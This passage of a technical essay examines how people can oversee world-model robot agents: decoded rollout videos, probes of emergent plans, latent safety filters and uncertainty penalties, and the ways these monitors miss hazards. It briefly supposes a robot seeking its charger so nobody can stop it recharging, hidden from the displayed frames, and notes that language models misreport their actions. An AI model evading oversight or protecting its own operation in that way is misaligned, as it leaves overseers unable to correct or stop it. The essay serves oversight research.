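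A model trained only to predict reward and value may keep even less. MuZero, an agent that plans its moves in games such as chess, trains its model to predict rewards, long-term values and its own likely moves. If the reward doesn't depend on a vase, the latent state can leave the vase out, and then no decoder can recover it. This is a serious problem for Vendrov's check, because people most need to see the harms that the cost leaves out.

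*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) notes that engineers can train an explicit world model to keep other features too. It tests how well agents' next five actions can be predicted from their internal states, and finds the plans of explicit planners such as MuZero easy to interpret. So an overseer might be able to read the planned moves but not see their consequences.

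Several people who replied to Vendrov doubted that splitting an agent into modules helps much. One wrote that LeCun's agent is still "a big old pile of vectors" with a cost function attached, and that nobody may understand what the cost means in the model's own terms. Another thought interpretability might be extraordinarily hard in this design, though worse in others. Vendrov answered that an explicit planner still provides a clear causal explanation for an action: the agent predicted that it would lead to a particular low-cost state. This is an advantage because engineers know which prediction to examine, but they still have to interpret it. If a JEPA predicts a state as 192 numbers, those numbers explain very little about why a robot moved until someone works out what they represent.

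Even a faithful decoder shows only what the model predicts, and *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) found that current image-to-video models do not reliably change their predictions when the physical situation changes.

### What happens after the last frame

The planner also cares about what comes after the last frame. If the rollout, meaning the sequence of predicted states, has $H$ steps, the planner minimises

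$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}C(s_t)+TC(s_H)$$

where the critic, $TC$, estimates all the cost still to come. Suppose a robot can spend the next three seconds walking to the sink or walking to its charger, and either walk costs 1. The critic assigns 6 to standing at the sink and 2 to standing at the charger, so the robot goes to the charger. A viewer sees it cross the room. If it wants to be near the charger so that nobody can keep it from recharging, as Byrnes feared, none of the frames will show this.

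Longer rollouts would show more, but prediction errors accumulate with each step. LeCun's hierarchical planner is meant to look further ahead by predicting more abstract states, such as being at an airport. A decoder would have to invent the details missing from such a state, including the route to the airport, which the lower levels have not planned yet.

A single rollout also shows only one possible future. If a plan injures someone one time in twenty, and the world model correctly represents that risk, ten independently sampled videos will all look harmless 60% of the time.

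### Would a viewer catch a failure?

The best evidence so far comes from world-action models, which are robot models that generate a video and the matching actions together. *GreenWAM* (Sidorov, Kornilov et al., 2026) compared such a model's predicted video with what its simulated robot then did on 50 two-armed tasks. Some scenes resembled the demonstrations, while others had new backgrounds, clutter, lighting and table heights.

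The researchers reviewed 20 failures of each kind. In the familiar scenes, the video had correctly predicted 19 of the 20 failures, such as a block that the gripper never released, blocks stacked in the wrong order, or an object dropped beside its target, but the robot still carried out the actions. Someone who knew the task and watched the video could probably have caught many of these failures. But each video covered only a short sequence of actions, so the mistake might have appeared only after most of the stack was built. The study did not test whether people could spot the mistakes in time.

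In the unfamiliar scenes, 13 of the 20 failures came from the model's perception of the scene. Either the video didn't match what happened, or the robot grasped the wrong object and the video showed it doing so. The robot succeeded in 85% of the episodes with the most accurate videos and 27% of those with the least accurate, which made up a third of the episodes. The videos are therefore least reliable in new surroundings, where a robot most needs supervision.

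People can learn something from such pictures. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) asked 70 people to work out why an agent had failed at a fictional coffee recipe in a simple video game. The agent was a DreamerV3 with an added reverse world model, which predicts the earlier state from a later state and the action between them. The reverse model generated an image of the state in which the agent would have chosen the right action. If the stove had been moved, for instance, the image could show it back in its usual place.

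Every participant saw a video and four snapshots of each failure, and 37 of them also saw the generated images. Everyone had to pick the right object and the right description of what had happened to it from 16 combinations. Those who saw the images were right 64.9% of the time, compared with 26.5% for those who didn't, and they took no longer. The hardest case was the removal of an object that the recipe didn't need, which 27% of people with the images got right, compared with 3% of those without.

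Singh and colleagues had deliberately made the agents brittle, and these people were explaining the agents' past failures, not deciding whether a plan was safe. The images also increased their trust in the system, although the agent had failed in every scenario they watched. An overseer who trusts a robot more because it shows pictures might check the pictures less carefully.

### Does the robot act on what the video shows?

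A planner chooses actions by their predicted outcomes, but the video a world-action model generates may have little effect on its actions. Generating the video is also slow, which gives engineers a reason to leave it out. In *Fast-WAM*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy to predict video but skipped generating it when the robot acted. This policy succeeded in 91.8% of trials on a simulated benchmark, compared with 90.6% and 91.3% for versions that generated the video and 83.8% for a version without video training. It chose its next 32 actions in 190 milliseconds. Nobody can watch and judge a clip that quickly, so a program would have to do most of the checking.

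Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, also find that the video makes little difference on familiar tasks. But under changed conditions, a policy that could use the predicted future succeeded 67.7% of the time, compared with 53.8% for one that could not. The generator starts from random noise and sharpens it into a video in ten passes. Nearly all the benefit came from the first pass, before any clear image had formed, and the other nine added at most 1.8 percentage points. Their own policy stops after the first pass, so there is no finished video for anyone to check.

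In *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the predicted futures that two policies use. Adding strong noise to the content of these futures changed the predicted actions by less than 1%. Reversing the order of the two future states cut success by 24–32% under changed conditions. So the prediction affects the action, but mostly through the order of events. Content may still matter, because noise can leave the outline of a scene intact. A stricter test would be to replace a cup in the predicted future with a child's hand and check whether the robot arm stops.

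Evidence is mixed on whether robots need finished images of the future. *GlanceWAM* (2026) reports that visual foresight while the robot acts improves success on simulated kitchen tasks by 7.8%. However, *iWAM* (2026) bases its actions on the video model's intermediate activations without generating video of the future, and the survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes other systems that never display the future they predict.

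LeCun's own design has the same gap when a fast policy, trained to imitate the planner, takes over from it. Suppose the planner would walk around the child but the policy has learned to go straight ahead. Showing the planner's route would reassure the viewer about a walk that isn't going to happen. Engineers could instead run the policy's own actions through the world model:

$$s_{t+1}=\text{Pred}\big(s_t,A(s_t)\big)$$

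This shows viewers the predicted consequences of the action the robot will take, and they can still refuse it. But it no longer shows why the robot chose that action, because the policy didn't use the prediction to choose it.

### Plans inside an agent with no planner

A network without a separate planner can still make plans, and researchers have read some of them. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The agent had learned by trial and error, with no explicit world model. For every square of the 8-by-8 board, they trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next enter the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The possible predictions were up, down, left, right or never.

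The probes did far better when given the agent's internal state than when given the board itself. Drawn as arrows, their outputs formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent replaced some that were blocked. When the agent had to wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate.

They then edited the plan. If $w_k$ is the probe's direction for an answer $k$, such as "never", they added it to the internal state $g$ at one square:

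$$g'_{x,y}=g_{x,y}+w_k$$

In 200 specially built levels, researchers edited one of the agent's layers to mark the short route as "never" and point the agent towards a longer one. The agent took the longer route in 90–99% of attempts, depending on the layer, compared with 28–34% when the edits used random directions of similar size. Making it push a box along a longer route was harder. Those edits worked in 56–81% of attempts, compared with 4–32% for random directions.

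Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced part of how another Sokoban network plans. Particular channels store future moves, and the connections between them encode part of a world model, namely how each move changes a position. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a path and erase its last few steps, so the network can switch to another route.

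Plans are unusually easy to find in Sokoban because the agent's internal state has the same grid layout as the board, and the researchers knew which moves to look for. A household robot's plans may not map onto anything as simple as a grid. Still, the experiments weaken Vendrov's contrast by showing that people can sometimes read and change the plans of a network with no built-in planner. They also mean that a fast policy may be following its own plan that doesn't appear in any displayed rollout.

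Vendrov himself asked whether the modules would stay separate. He wrote that if engineers trained the whole agent together, the world model or the configurator might start learning its own policies, which would make the displayed plan less informative. One commenter was fairly optimistic that a world model could stay just a world model, while another argued that each module has an incentive to optimise something to do its job. The Sokoban agent doesn't settle this, because it was rewarded in training for solving puzzles. Training only on prediction puts less pressure on a world model to develop plans, so training it separately seems a sensible precaution.

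### A video of the future and a written reason

A predicted video shows what the model expects to happen, and it can soon be checked against what the robot's cameras record. *When to Trust Imagination* (2026) uses this check to monitor a robot as it works. A small network compares the predicted future with the camera images and decides whether to continue or replan. Written reasoning, which is meant to explain why the model acts, is harder to verify because there is no recording of the model's motives to compare it with, and language models sometimes leave out or misreport what they did.

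But text can cover much that a video cannot. A robot that puts scissors on a high shelf may be keeping them from a child or hiding them from their owner, and the video could be identical in both cases. A language model can write down which of these it intends and what it plans to do an hour later. What it writes may be false, but it gives an overseer something to question.

An explicit planner's costs determine its choice, so they can provide a different kind of reason. Engineers could display the costs of the chosen plan beside those of the runner-up. For the soup robot, this table would show that it took the detour to stay away from the child. Such a table works well for terms that engineers wrote, but the critic's entry would be a single unexplained number. The table would also leave out considerations that nobody included in the costs, such as who owns the bicycle that a robot is fetching.

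## Safety filters over latent states

When a robot chooses its next 32 actions in a fifth of a second, nobody has time to watch a video of them first. Engineers can leave that check to a safety filter, a program that examines each action just before the robot takes it and substitutes a safer one if the action would make a failure unavoidable. A guardrail cost inside the planner is one term in a sum, so enough progress towards the goal can outweigh it. A filter acts after the planner has chosen, so progress towards the goal doesn't affect whether it replaces an action. It also works without a planner, so it could still check LeCun's agent after a fast policy has taken over from planning.

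*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety filter into a monitor that judges the proposed action, a fallback policy that keeps the system safe, and a rule for when the fallback takes over. In its running example, a car on a race track, engineers know the car's equations of motion and can write down which positions are off the track. This is hard to do for sweets sliding out of a soft bag, so *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) replaces the equations with a world model and the written rule with labelled images.

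### From labelled images to an override

People first go through the robot's recordings and label each image as a failure or not. Write $z$ for the latent state of an image. A classifier $\ell$ learns to give safe states $z^+$ a positive score and failures $z^-$ a negative one, by minimising

$$\operatorname{mean}\,\max\big(0,\;\delta-\ell(z^+)\big)+\operatorname{mean}\,\max\big(0,\;\delta+\ell(z^-)\big)$$

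This reaches zero when every safe image scores at least $\delta$ and every failure at most $-\delta$. The states with $\ell(z)<0$ make up the failure set.

The classifier alone would react too late. If a robot yanks the closed end of an open bag upwards, the sweets are going to fall even though none has left the bag yet. So a second network, the value function $V$, learns the worst score the robot will meet from now on if it does its best to stay safe:

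$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\;\max_a V(z'_a)\Big\},\qquad z'_a=\text{Pred}(z,a)$$

This is the safety Bellman equation. It comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a part of control theory used to find which states lead to failure whatever the controller does.

Take a strip with positions 0, 1 and 2, and let $\ell(x)=x-0.5$. Position 0 is a failure. A slope drags anything at 1 down to 0, while an agent at 2 can stay there or step to 1. The values are

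$$V(1)=\min\{0.5,\;V(0)\}=\min\{0.5,\,-0.5\}=-0.5$$

$$V(2)=\min\{1.5,\;\max(V(1),V(2))\}=1.5$$

Position 1 looks safe to the classifier, which scores it 0.5, but an agent there is already lost.

The filter runs the proposed action $a_{\text{task}}$ through the world model for one step and checks the value of the resulting state:

$$a=\begin{cases}a_{\text{task}} & \text{if } V(z'_{a_{\text{task}}})>\epsilon\\[2pt] \arg\max_{a} V(z'_a) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

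If an agent at position 2 proposes a step to 1, the filter keeps it at 2. In theory $\epsilon$ can be 0, but Nakamura and colleagues set it to 0.3 or 0.4 to allow for errors in the networks.

Strictly, the equation accepts any $V(2)$ between −0.5 and 1.5, because the value of staying at 2 is $V(2)$ itself. The researchers therefore train on a discounted version, which has only one solution:

$$V(z)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(z)+\gamma\min\Big\{\ell(z),\;\max_a V(z'_a)\Big\}$$

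With $\gamma=0.9$, this gives 1.5 for position 2 and −0.4 for position 1. But discounting weakens warnings about distant failures. On a longer slope where every position scores 0.5 and the bottom scores −0.5, a position $n$ steps from the bottom has the value $0.5-\gamma^n$. With $\gamma=0.9$, this is positive when $n$ is 7 or more, so a filter with a threshold of 0 would let an agent step onto a slope it can't get off. A $\gamma$ closer to 1 or a higher threshold gives an earlier warning.

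If the world model predicts several possible next states, the value function averages over them. If an action leads to a value of 1 in 95% of cases and −1 in the other 5%, its average value is 0.9, and the filter accepts it. Nakamura and colleagues mention that engineers could use the worst of several samples instead.

The value function and the fallback policy learn by trial and error inside the world model, so this stage of training requires no demonstrations of recovery and causes no real spills.

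### Red blocks and an open bag

The first test used a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, a problem simple enough to solve exactly. Working from images, the filter's fallback policy kept the car safe from 240 of the 250 starting points where a perfect driver could stay safe. A version with access to the car's true position kept it safe from 246. When the researchers trained the world model on recordings that contained no right turns, the filter classified a state as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car.

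In the second test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks as long as neither fell over. On one recording, the value function flagged a failure at step 14, as the blocks began to tip, while the classifier flagged it at step 28, when they were lying down.

The team had trained the arm's policy with a penalty for knocking blocks over and tuned the weights in its reward. The arm still toppled a block in 36% of 50 runs, because the reward for lifting the green block outweighed the penalty. With the filter, it toppled a block in 20% of runs and lifted the green block without toppling a red one in the rest. Some of this difference could be due to chance, since there were only 50 runs. The arm toppled a block in 28% of runs when it used a rival filter that estimates the risk of failure. A stricter setting of that filter lowered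 this to 22%, but the arm then failed to finish 70% of its runs.

The third test used a real arm and an open bag of Skittles. The world model was a version of DINO-WM trained on 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movement, 150 of careful lifts and 150 of spills. The researchers trained an unsafe policy on demonstrations that lifted the bag by its closed end while the opening was sealed. On an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15, and three of those four lost a single sweet. A well-trained policy lost one sweet in 15 runs with or without the filter, so the filter didn't hurt its performance.

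The same filter also worked when a person steered the arm by remote control. It blocked a sharp pull on the closed end, slowed a sideways swing, and let a lift by the open end proceed unchanged.

The filter also worked with Skittles bags in other colours and with a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised them as bags of sweets while the world model predicted that they would move like Skittles bags. What a filter should do when its predictions are wrong or the scene is unfamiliar is a separate problem. The researchers also state that the filter can only prevent outcomes the world model can predict, so the recordings need to include some failures. It is easy to spill sweets 150 times, but engineers cannot collect 150 recordings of children being scalded, so they would need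 dolls, simulators or labelled near misses instead.

### Changing what the filter forbids

Each new rule for this filter requires new labels and a newly trained value function. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, let the user show the robot a picture of what it must avoid. They replace the classifier's score with a measure of how unlike the forbidden picture the current state is:

$$\ell(z;z_c)=-\cos\big(P(z),\,P(z_c)\big)$$

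Here $z_c$ is the latent state of the user's image, and the projector $P$ is a small network trained so that similar outputs mean similar situations. A state belongs to the failure set if its score is at or below a threshold. The value function is trained with randomly chosen images from the recordings treated as forbidden, so it can use a new image immediately at run time.

The team sets the threshold by conformal calibration, a statistical method that needs only examples. Suppose a user has marked 99 pairs of images as close enough to count as the same failure. To catch 90% of failures, the team sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold. A new failure drawn in the same way then has at least a 90% chance of falling within the failure set. This guarantee covers the similarity score but not the value function, which makes errors of its own.

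A real robot arm then swept chocolates across a table while avoiding regions that users had specified with pictures. The chocolates came closer to these regions than the threshold less than 2% of the time. Three ordinary filters were each trained for one region. When a forbidden region lay between two of those regions, AnySafe recognised it, but all three filters missed it. Removing the projector lowered AnySafe's average accuracy on safe and unsafe states in the car simulation from 94% to 76%.

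A picture of a forbidden outcome, like a goal picture, also shows irrelevant things such as the lamp and the curtains. The projector filters these out because it learned from pairs scored by how far apart the objects were. But someone first had to choose position as the criterion. With this projector, a photograph of a broken vase would make the robot keep objects away from that spot on the table, but the robot could still break the vase somewhere else. Agrawal and colleagues also limit their claims to pictures like those in the world model's training data.

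A sentence can specify more selectively what a filter should avoid. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trains one filter to follow instructions such as "avoid the milk box". The filter takes its latent state from the image-and-text part of π0.5 and was trained in a simulator without a world model, so it belongs with the methods that attach language.

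In a block-placing task, the filter reduced the share of runs in which the arm hit a forbidden object from 76% to 46%, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. In a table-wiping task, it reduced collisions only from 84% to 72%, and the share of dirt removed fell from 62% to 6%. The filter did respond to the words of the order. In the block-placing task, when the controller headed for an object the order named, the arm touched it 26% of the time, compared with 74% for an object the order didn't mention. With objects new to the filter, these figures were 52% and 60%, so most of the difference disappeared.

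Users can change what this filter prohibits without retraining, as they easily can with a language interface. But this works poorly so far, and the prohibitions were short and followed a template.

### Gentler corrections and other robots

A filter that switches abruptly to its fallback can prevent a spill and also prevent the robot from ever picking up the bag. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, look instead for the smallest change to the proposed action that is safe enough. With $Q(z,a)$ for the value of taking action $a$ in state $z$, and $a_{\text{safe}}$ for the fallback's action, the filter solves

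$$\min_a\;\lVert a-a_{\text{task}}\rVert\quad\text{where}\quad Q(z,a)-\epsilon\;\ge\;\alpha\,\big(Q(z,a_{\text{safe}})-\epsilon\big)$$

Suppose $\epsilon=0$ and $\alpha=0.8$. If the safest available action has a value of 1, the robot may take any action with a value of at least 0.8. If the best value on the next step is 0.8, the limit becomes 0.64. The robot can use at most a fifth of its remaining safety margin at each step, so it slows down as it nears the edge instead of reaching it at speed and stopping abruptly.

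An ordinary latent filter can't do this well, for two reasons. First, its classifier's output jumps from about one positive value to one negative value, so nearly every action looks equally safe until the last moment. Nakamura and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the steepness of $V$ is at most a fixed multiple of the steepness of $\ell$, so a smooth $\ell$ is sufficient for a smooth $V$. They therefore train $\ell$ with a penalty on steep slopes. Second, the value function is trained mainly on the fallback's cautious actions, but this filter must evaluate the bolder ones the task requires, so they train it on both kinds. On a real robot arm, 80% of runs were both safe and successful, compared with 38% for a switching filter.

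Filters may also transfer between robots, though less well. The same hand movement can swing one robot's elbow into an obstacle but not another's. In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a filter on four simulated two-armed robots at a time and tested it on a fifth. Collisions fell from 64.1% of runs to 39.8% on the training robots and 49.8% on the new one. When the new robot was one called Piper, however, the filter raised collisions from 51.6% to 56%. The filter's definition of failure was based on exact distances in the simulator, which a household robot would not have.

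### What the encoder leaves out

Even a perfect value function evaluates only latent states. If the encoder doesn't capture whether the kitchen floor is wet, a robot about to carry soup across it has the same latent state either way, so the filter must make the same decision in both cases.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, call the set of real situations that share a latent state a fibre. Write $h(x)$ for the safety of a real situation $x$, $x_z$ for one reference situation on the fibre, and $D(z)$ for the most that safety can drop between $x_z$ and any other situation on it. Then

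$$h(x)\ge h(x_z)-D(z)$$

If the dry floor has a safety of 1 and the wet floor −0.2, the difference $D(z)$ is 1.2, and a proof that the dry floor is safe doesn't establish whether the real floor is. A second margin has to cover errors in the world model's predictions. Engineers can calculate these margins only if they know the true situation, and a robot in a kitchen doesn't have that information.

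So Mootz and colleagues measure something they can count. They take recorded actions labelled safe or hazardous and group similar latent states and actions into cells. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard. Imagine three cells:

| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 8 |

A filter that makes one decision per cell and blocks every recorded hazard has to refuse every action in B and C. This includes 60 of the 100 safe actions, so the overlap is 60%. A trained classifier can make finer distinctions within a cell, but no classifier can separate two situations with exactly the same latent state.

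The filter was tested on a ball in a U-shaped maze. Each episode placed a block somewhere in the maze, and the block's position was visible only in the camera images. If the filter refused an action, the ball braked. An action counted as hazardous if the ball touched a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards.

The study compares three ways to use the safety labels: training a classifier on top of a finished JEPA world model, adding the labels to the world model's own training, and training a separate encoder just for the filter. The researchers calibrated all three to accept about 2% of hazards. They also made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, making the same action safe in one scene and hazardous in the other.

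| Where the filter gets its latent state | Overlap | Pairs judged correctly | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 96–97% | 0% | 30.2% | 15.3% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 10% | 31.8% | 11.6% |
| Separate encoder | 44–46% | 86% | 16.1% | 2.9% |

The world model's encoder had discarded almost all information about the block, although the block was clearly visible. Training to predict the next latent state allows this, because whatever the encoder leaves out is also missing from the target. Adding the labels to the world model's training barely helped.

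The last column is the most worrying for safety. All three filters missed about 2% of hazards overall, as calibrated, but the filter on the world model's latent state missed 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused, offset by a lower miss rate on the others. A guarantee about the average miss rate can hide a much higher rate for hazards that the encoder doesn't represent.

The refusals matter too, because people tend to switch off a safety device that keeps stopping the machine. The planner reached 72% of the reachable goals without a filter, 39% and 32% with the first two filters, and 72% with the filter that used a separate encoder. That third filter also cut collisions with the block from 11% of episodes to 1%. Its rate of wall contacts was 6%, compared with 1% and 0% for the other two filters and 37% without a filter.

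These results come from one maze and one world model. The 2% guarantee applies to random actions like those in the recordings, and a planner may choose different ones. Braking is an unusually good fallback for a ball because a ball at rest harms nobody. A robot that freezes with a hot pan in its hand may still burn someone. The separate encoder learned to keep information about the block because the labels covered collisions with blocks, and its training would not teach it to keep information about a hazard that nobody had labelled.

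### Which harms show in a single image?

Nakamura and colleagues assume that one observation is enough to tell whether a failure has happened. This is true of spilled sweets, toppled blocks and broken plates. A label can also mark a dangerous situation, such as medicine within a child's reach, before any harm occurs. Labeling such situations is often the only way to cover slow harms, because a value function trained on short imagined rollouts won't connect an open bottle with a poisoning an hour later.

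Labels of this kind are laborious to produce, so Tabbara and colleagues tested whether eleven models that read images and text could supply them. The best, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 95.2% of the safe scenes but only 56.4% of the failures. This may be partly because they counted it as a failure if the robot had moved an object from its original position, and a single image doesn't show where the object started.

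Some harms depend on what happened earlier. A clean-looking knife that has just cut raw chicken shouldn't touch the salad. Engineers could handle this by adding a memory to the state:

$$m_{t+1}=\max(m_t,\,c_t)$$

Here $c_t$ is 1 when the knife touches raw chicken and 0 otherwise, so $m$ becomes 1 at the first contact and stays at 1. A classifier can then recognise the failure "knife touches salad while $m=1$" from a single state. A full version would reset $m$ when someone washes the knife. Each rule of this kind needs its own memory, and an engineer has to think of the rule first.

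The labels also don't record how severe a failure is. A dropped biscuit and a scalded child both score below zero, and the size of a classifier's score reflects how easy the failure is to detect, not how much harm it causes. This matters most when every option is bad. If a robot is about to drop a pot whatever it does, its fallback policy picks the action with the highest $V$, which could be the one where the spill is hardest to see.

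Labelling can't help when the harm depends on permission, as with the bicycles in the rack, because the camera doesn't record permission and even a separate encoder can't recover it. In the maze study's terms, the permitted and forbidden cases share every cell, so the overlap is 100%. A filter calibrated to prevent nearly all thefts would have to stop the robot from fetching nearly any bicycle, including one that belongs to the robot's owner.

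## Prediction error and uncertainty as reasons to act cautiously

A latent safety filter is only as reliable as its world model's predictions, as the spilled M&M's showed. A robot would be safer if it acted more cautiously when its predictions were likely to be wrong.

Planning makes this more urgent, because a planner tends to pick plans that its model overrates. With 1,000 equally good plans, the one that looks best will on average look better than it is by about 3.2 standard deviations of the error, the same as when the errors are in a learned cost. A world model's errors also tend to be largest where it had little training data. Suppose 900 of the plans resemble the training data and have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, while the other 100 are unfamiliar and have errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-looking familiar plan will look about 0.3 better than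 it is and the best-looking unfamiliar plan about 2.5 better, so the planner will almost always choose an unfamiliar one.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a prediction error in a world model trained without any examples of a simulated car entering a forbidden zone. When the model had to predict a drive into the zone, it predicted that the car would jump back out to a safe spot. A planner using this model would treat the zone as harmless.

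### Ignorance and chance

More training videos won't let a model predict exactly how a dropped tomato will bounce, because that uncertainty comes from chance. If a robot has handled only steel pans and now has to lift a glass one, its uncertainty is epistemic, and a few recordings of glass pans would reduce it. A robot that avoided both kinds equally would refuse harmless tasks whose details are unpredictable, such as tossing a salad.

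To detect epistemic uncertainty, engineers usually train several networks on the same data from different random starting points. The networks learn similar predictions where data are plentiful and often differ where data are scarce. If network $k$ predicts the distribution $p_k$ for the next state, and $H$ measures how spread out a distribution is, their disagreement is

$$u(s,a)=H\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\Big)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k)$$

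Suppose four networks each predict a 50% chance that a glass will break. The pooled prediction and each separate prediction have a spread of 1 bit, so $u=0$ and all the uncertainty is due to chance. If two networks instead predict a 100% chance and the other two predict 0%, the pooled prediction still has a spread of 1 bit, but each separate prediction has none, so $u=1$.

Engineers can also estimate how common a situation was in the training data. This estimate has to include the action as well as the predicted state, because a faulty model can predict a familiar state after an unfamiliar action, as it did with the jumping car. In another car test, Seo and colleagues built filters from different signals and averaged each filter's accuracy on safe and unsafe states. The filter that used disagreement scored 94%, compared with 92% for the density of states and actions together and 77% for the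 density of states alone.

A third signal is prediction error, the same gap between predicted and encoded states that counted as surprise in V-JEPA's physics tests. It measures a mistake directly, but only after the robot has acted, whereas engineers can compute disagreement and density beforehand.

### Charging for unfamiliar plans

The simplest precaution is to add the disagreement to the planner's cost:

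$$\tilde C(p)=C(p)+\lambda\,u(p)$$

Suppose an unfamiliar plan has a predicted cost of 1.0 and a disagreement of 0.8, and a familiar one has a cost of 1.5 and a disagreement of 0.1. With $\lambda=1$ the totals are 1.8 and 1.6, so the planner chooses the familiar plan. It would choose the unfamiliar one if $\lambda$ were below about 0.71.

This penalty comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from fixed recordings and can't try anything out to correct its model. In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) subtracted $\lambda u$ from the reward at every imagined step. They proved that if $u is never smaller than the model's true error, and $\lambda$ is large enough, the total penalised reward is a lower bound on what the agent will earn in reality. The planner therefore can't gain from its model's mistakes.

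The most general version of the proof requires a $\lambda$ of 99 if rewards never exceed 1 and each step into the future counts 1% less than the one before. The penalty for an error estimate of only 0.01 is then about as large as the largest reward for a step. The proof also requires a $u$ that is guaranteed to exceed the true error, which no one has, so Yu and colleagues used the variance that their networks predicted. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), they tried only the largest predicted variance, which measures randomness in outcomes, and later researchers tried other ensemble measures. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) now describes disagreement as the typical choice.

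MOReL, another method from 2020, ends an imagined run as soon as uncertainty passes a fixed limit. A limit of 0.5 would rule out the unfamiliar plan above, however good its predicted outcome. Yu and colleagues argue for the softer penalty because it lets an agent take a few risky steps and then return to familiar ground. That may suit a simulated runner better than a robot carrying boiling soup, which could burn someone during those steps.

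*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies MOPO's penalty to real robots. But Seo and colleagues found that the penalty was not enough for safety in a simulated task with stacked blocks, where a policy trained with it failed in 63% of runs, and in 95% when they changed the blocks' size, weight and friction. Adding a filter that refuses unfamiliar actions reduced the failure rates to 26% and 36%, although the arm then left 33% and 23% of runs unfinished.

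### Treating the unfamiliar as a failure

That filter works like the latent safety filters already described, with one addition. Besides the failures that people have labelled, it counts any transition as a failure if the disagreement exceeds a limit $\epsilon$. If $\ell(z)$ is the classifier's safety score and $\kappa$ is a positive constant, the new score is

$$\tilde\ell(z,u)=\min\{\ell(z),\;\kappa(\epsilon-u)\}$$

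The value function trains on this score, so it also learns which states lead unavoidably to unfamiliar ones.

In the main block task, an arm had to pull out the middle block of three and leave the top one resting on the bottom one. Over 1,000 starting positions, a policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning failed in 41% of runs with no filter, 30% with the ordinary latent filter and 20% with the new one. The new filter also left 8% of runs unfinished, compared with 1% for the ordinary one.

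The team then used a real arm to play Jenga, with a world model trained on 720 recordings. They replayed 50 sequences of actions that had each brought down the tower. It still fell in 82% of replays with the ordinary filter, but in only 8% with the new one. The effect is large, though the blocks always started in the same arrangement. Since every sequence had brought down the tower before, the replays don't show how often the new filter stops good moves. A person steering the arm by remote control could still tilt and pull out blocks with the filter on.

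The new filter helps more when the data are poor. With 1,000 careful drives and 50 random ones, the new filter classified a simulated car's states with 93% average accuracy, compared with 84% for the ordinary filter. With 500 random drives, both reached 97%.

Seo and colleagues also have the robot halt and wait for a person if even the fallback action has a disagreement above $\epsilon$. This lets the robot defer to a person when it is uncertain, without using language. In the Jenga task, it carried on when the team changed the colour of the target block and halted when they changed the scene drastically.

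Accuracy depends heavily on the limit $\epsilon$. In the car test, raising it by 0.3 lowered average accuracy from 94% to 71%. The team set the limit by conformal calibration, which AnySafe also uses for its forbidden pictures. For Jenga, they held back 30 recordings from training and found the level of disagreement that 90% of each recording's steps stayed below. They used the 28th smallest of these 30 levels as the limit. A new run drawn from the same source has at least a 90% chance of keeping 90% of its steps below this limit.

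The guarantee limits false alarms in familiar situations. It doesn't cover how many unfamiliar situations the filter will catch, because the team had no labelled examples of them for calibration. It also requires the new run to be exchangeable with the 30 recorded runs, meaning that nobody could tell if it were shuffled in among them. A run in a different kitchen isn't exchangeable with them, and a filter that overrides the robot's actions can itself produce runs unlike the recordings.

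### When the networks agree and are wrong

All the networks learn from the same data, so they can all make the same mistake. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on 1,500 simulated drives and then added a slippery zone in which the car went 1.5 times as fast. The networks disagreed no more inside the zone than outside it, because every network had learned the old speed. Their disagreement stayed below the limit until the car hit an obstacle.

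Long rollouts cause a different problem, because disagreement can stop tracking prediction error. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested the kind of world model used by Dreamer on four simulated tasks. They started 50-step rollouts from the least familiar states they could find and compared the predicted body positions with the simulator's under the same actions. Disagreement began high and soon fell to the level of familiar states, while the predictions kept getting worse. The rollouts had drifted back towards situations that were common in training, whether or not the body could actually have reached them. The trained agent also tended to do well in those situations, so the model consistently predicted too much reward.

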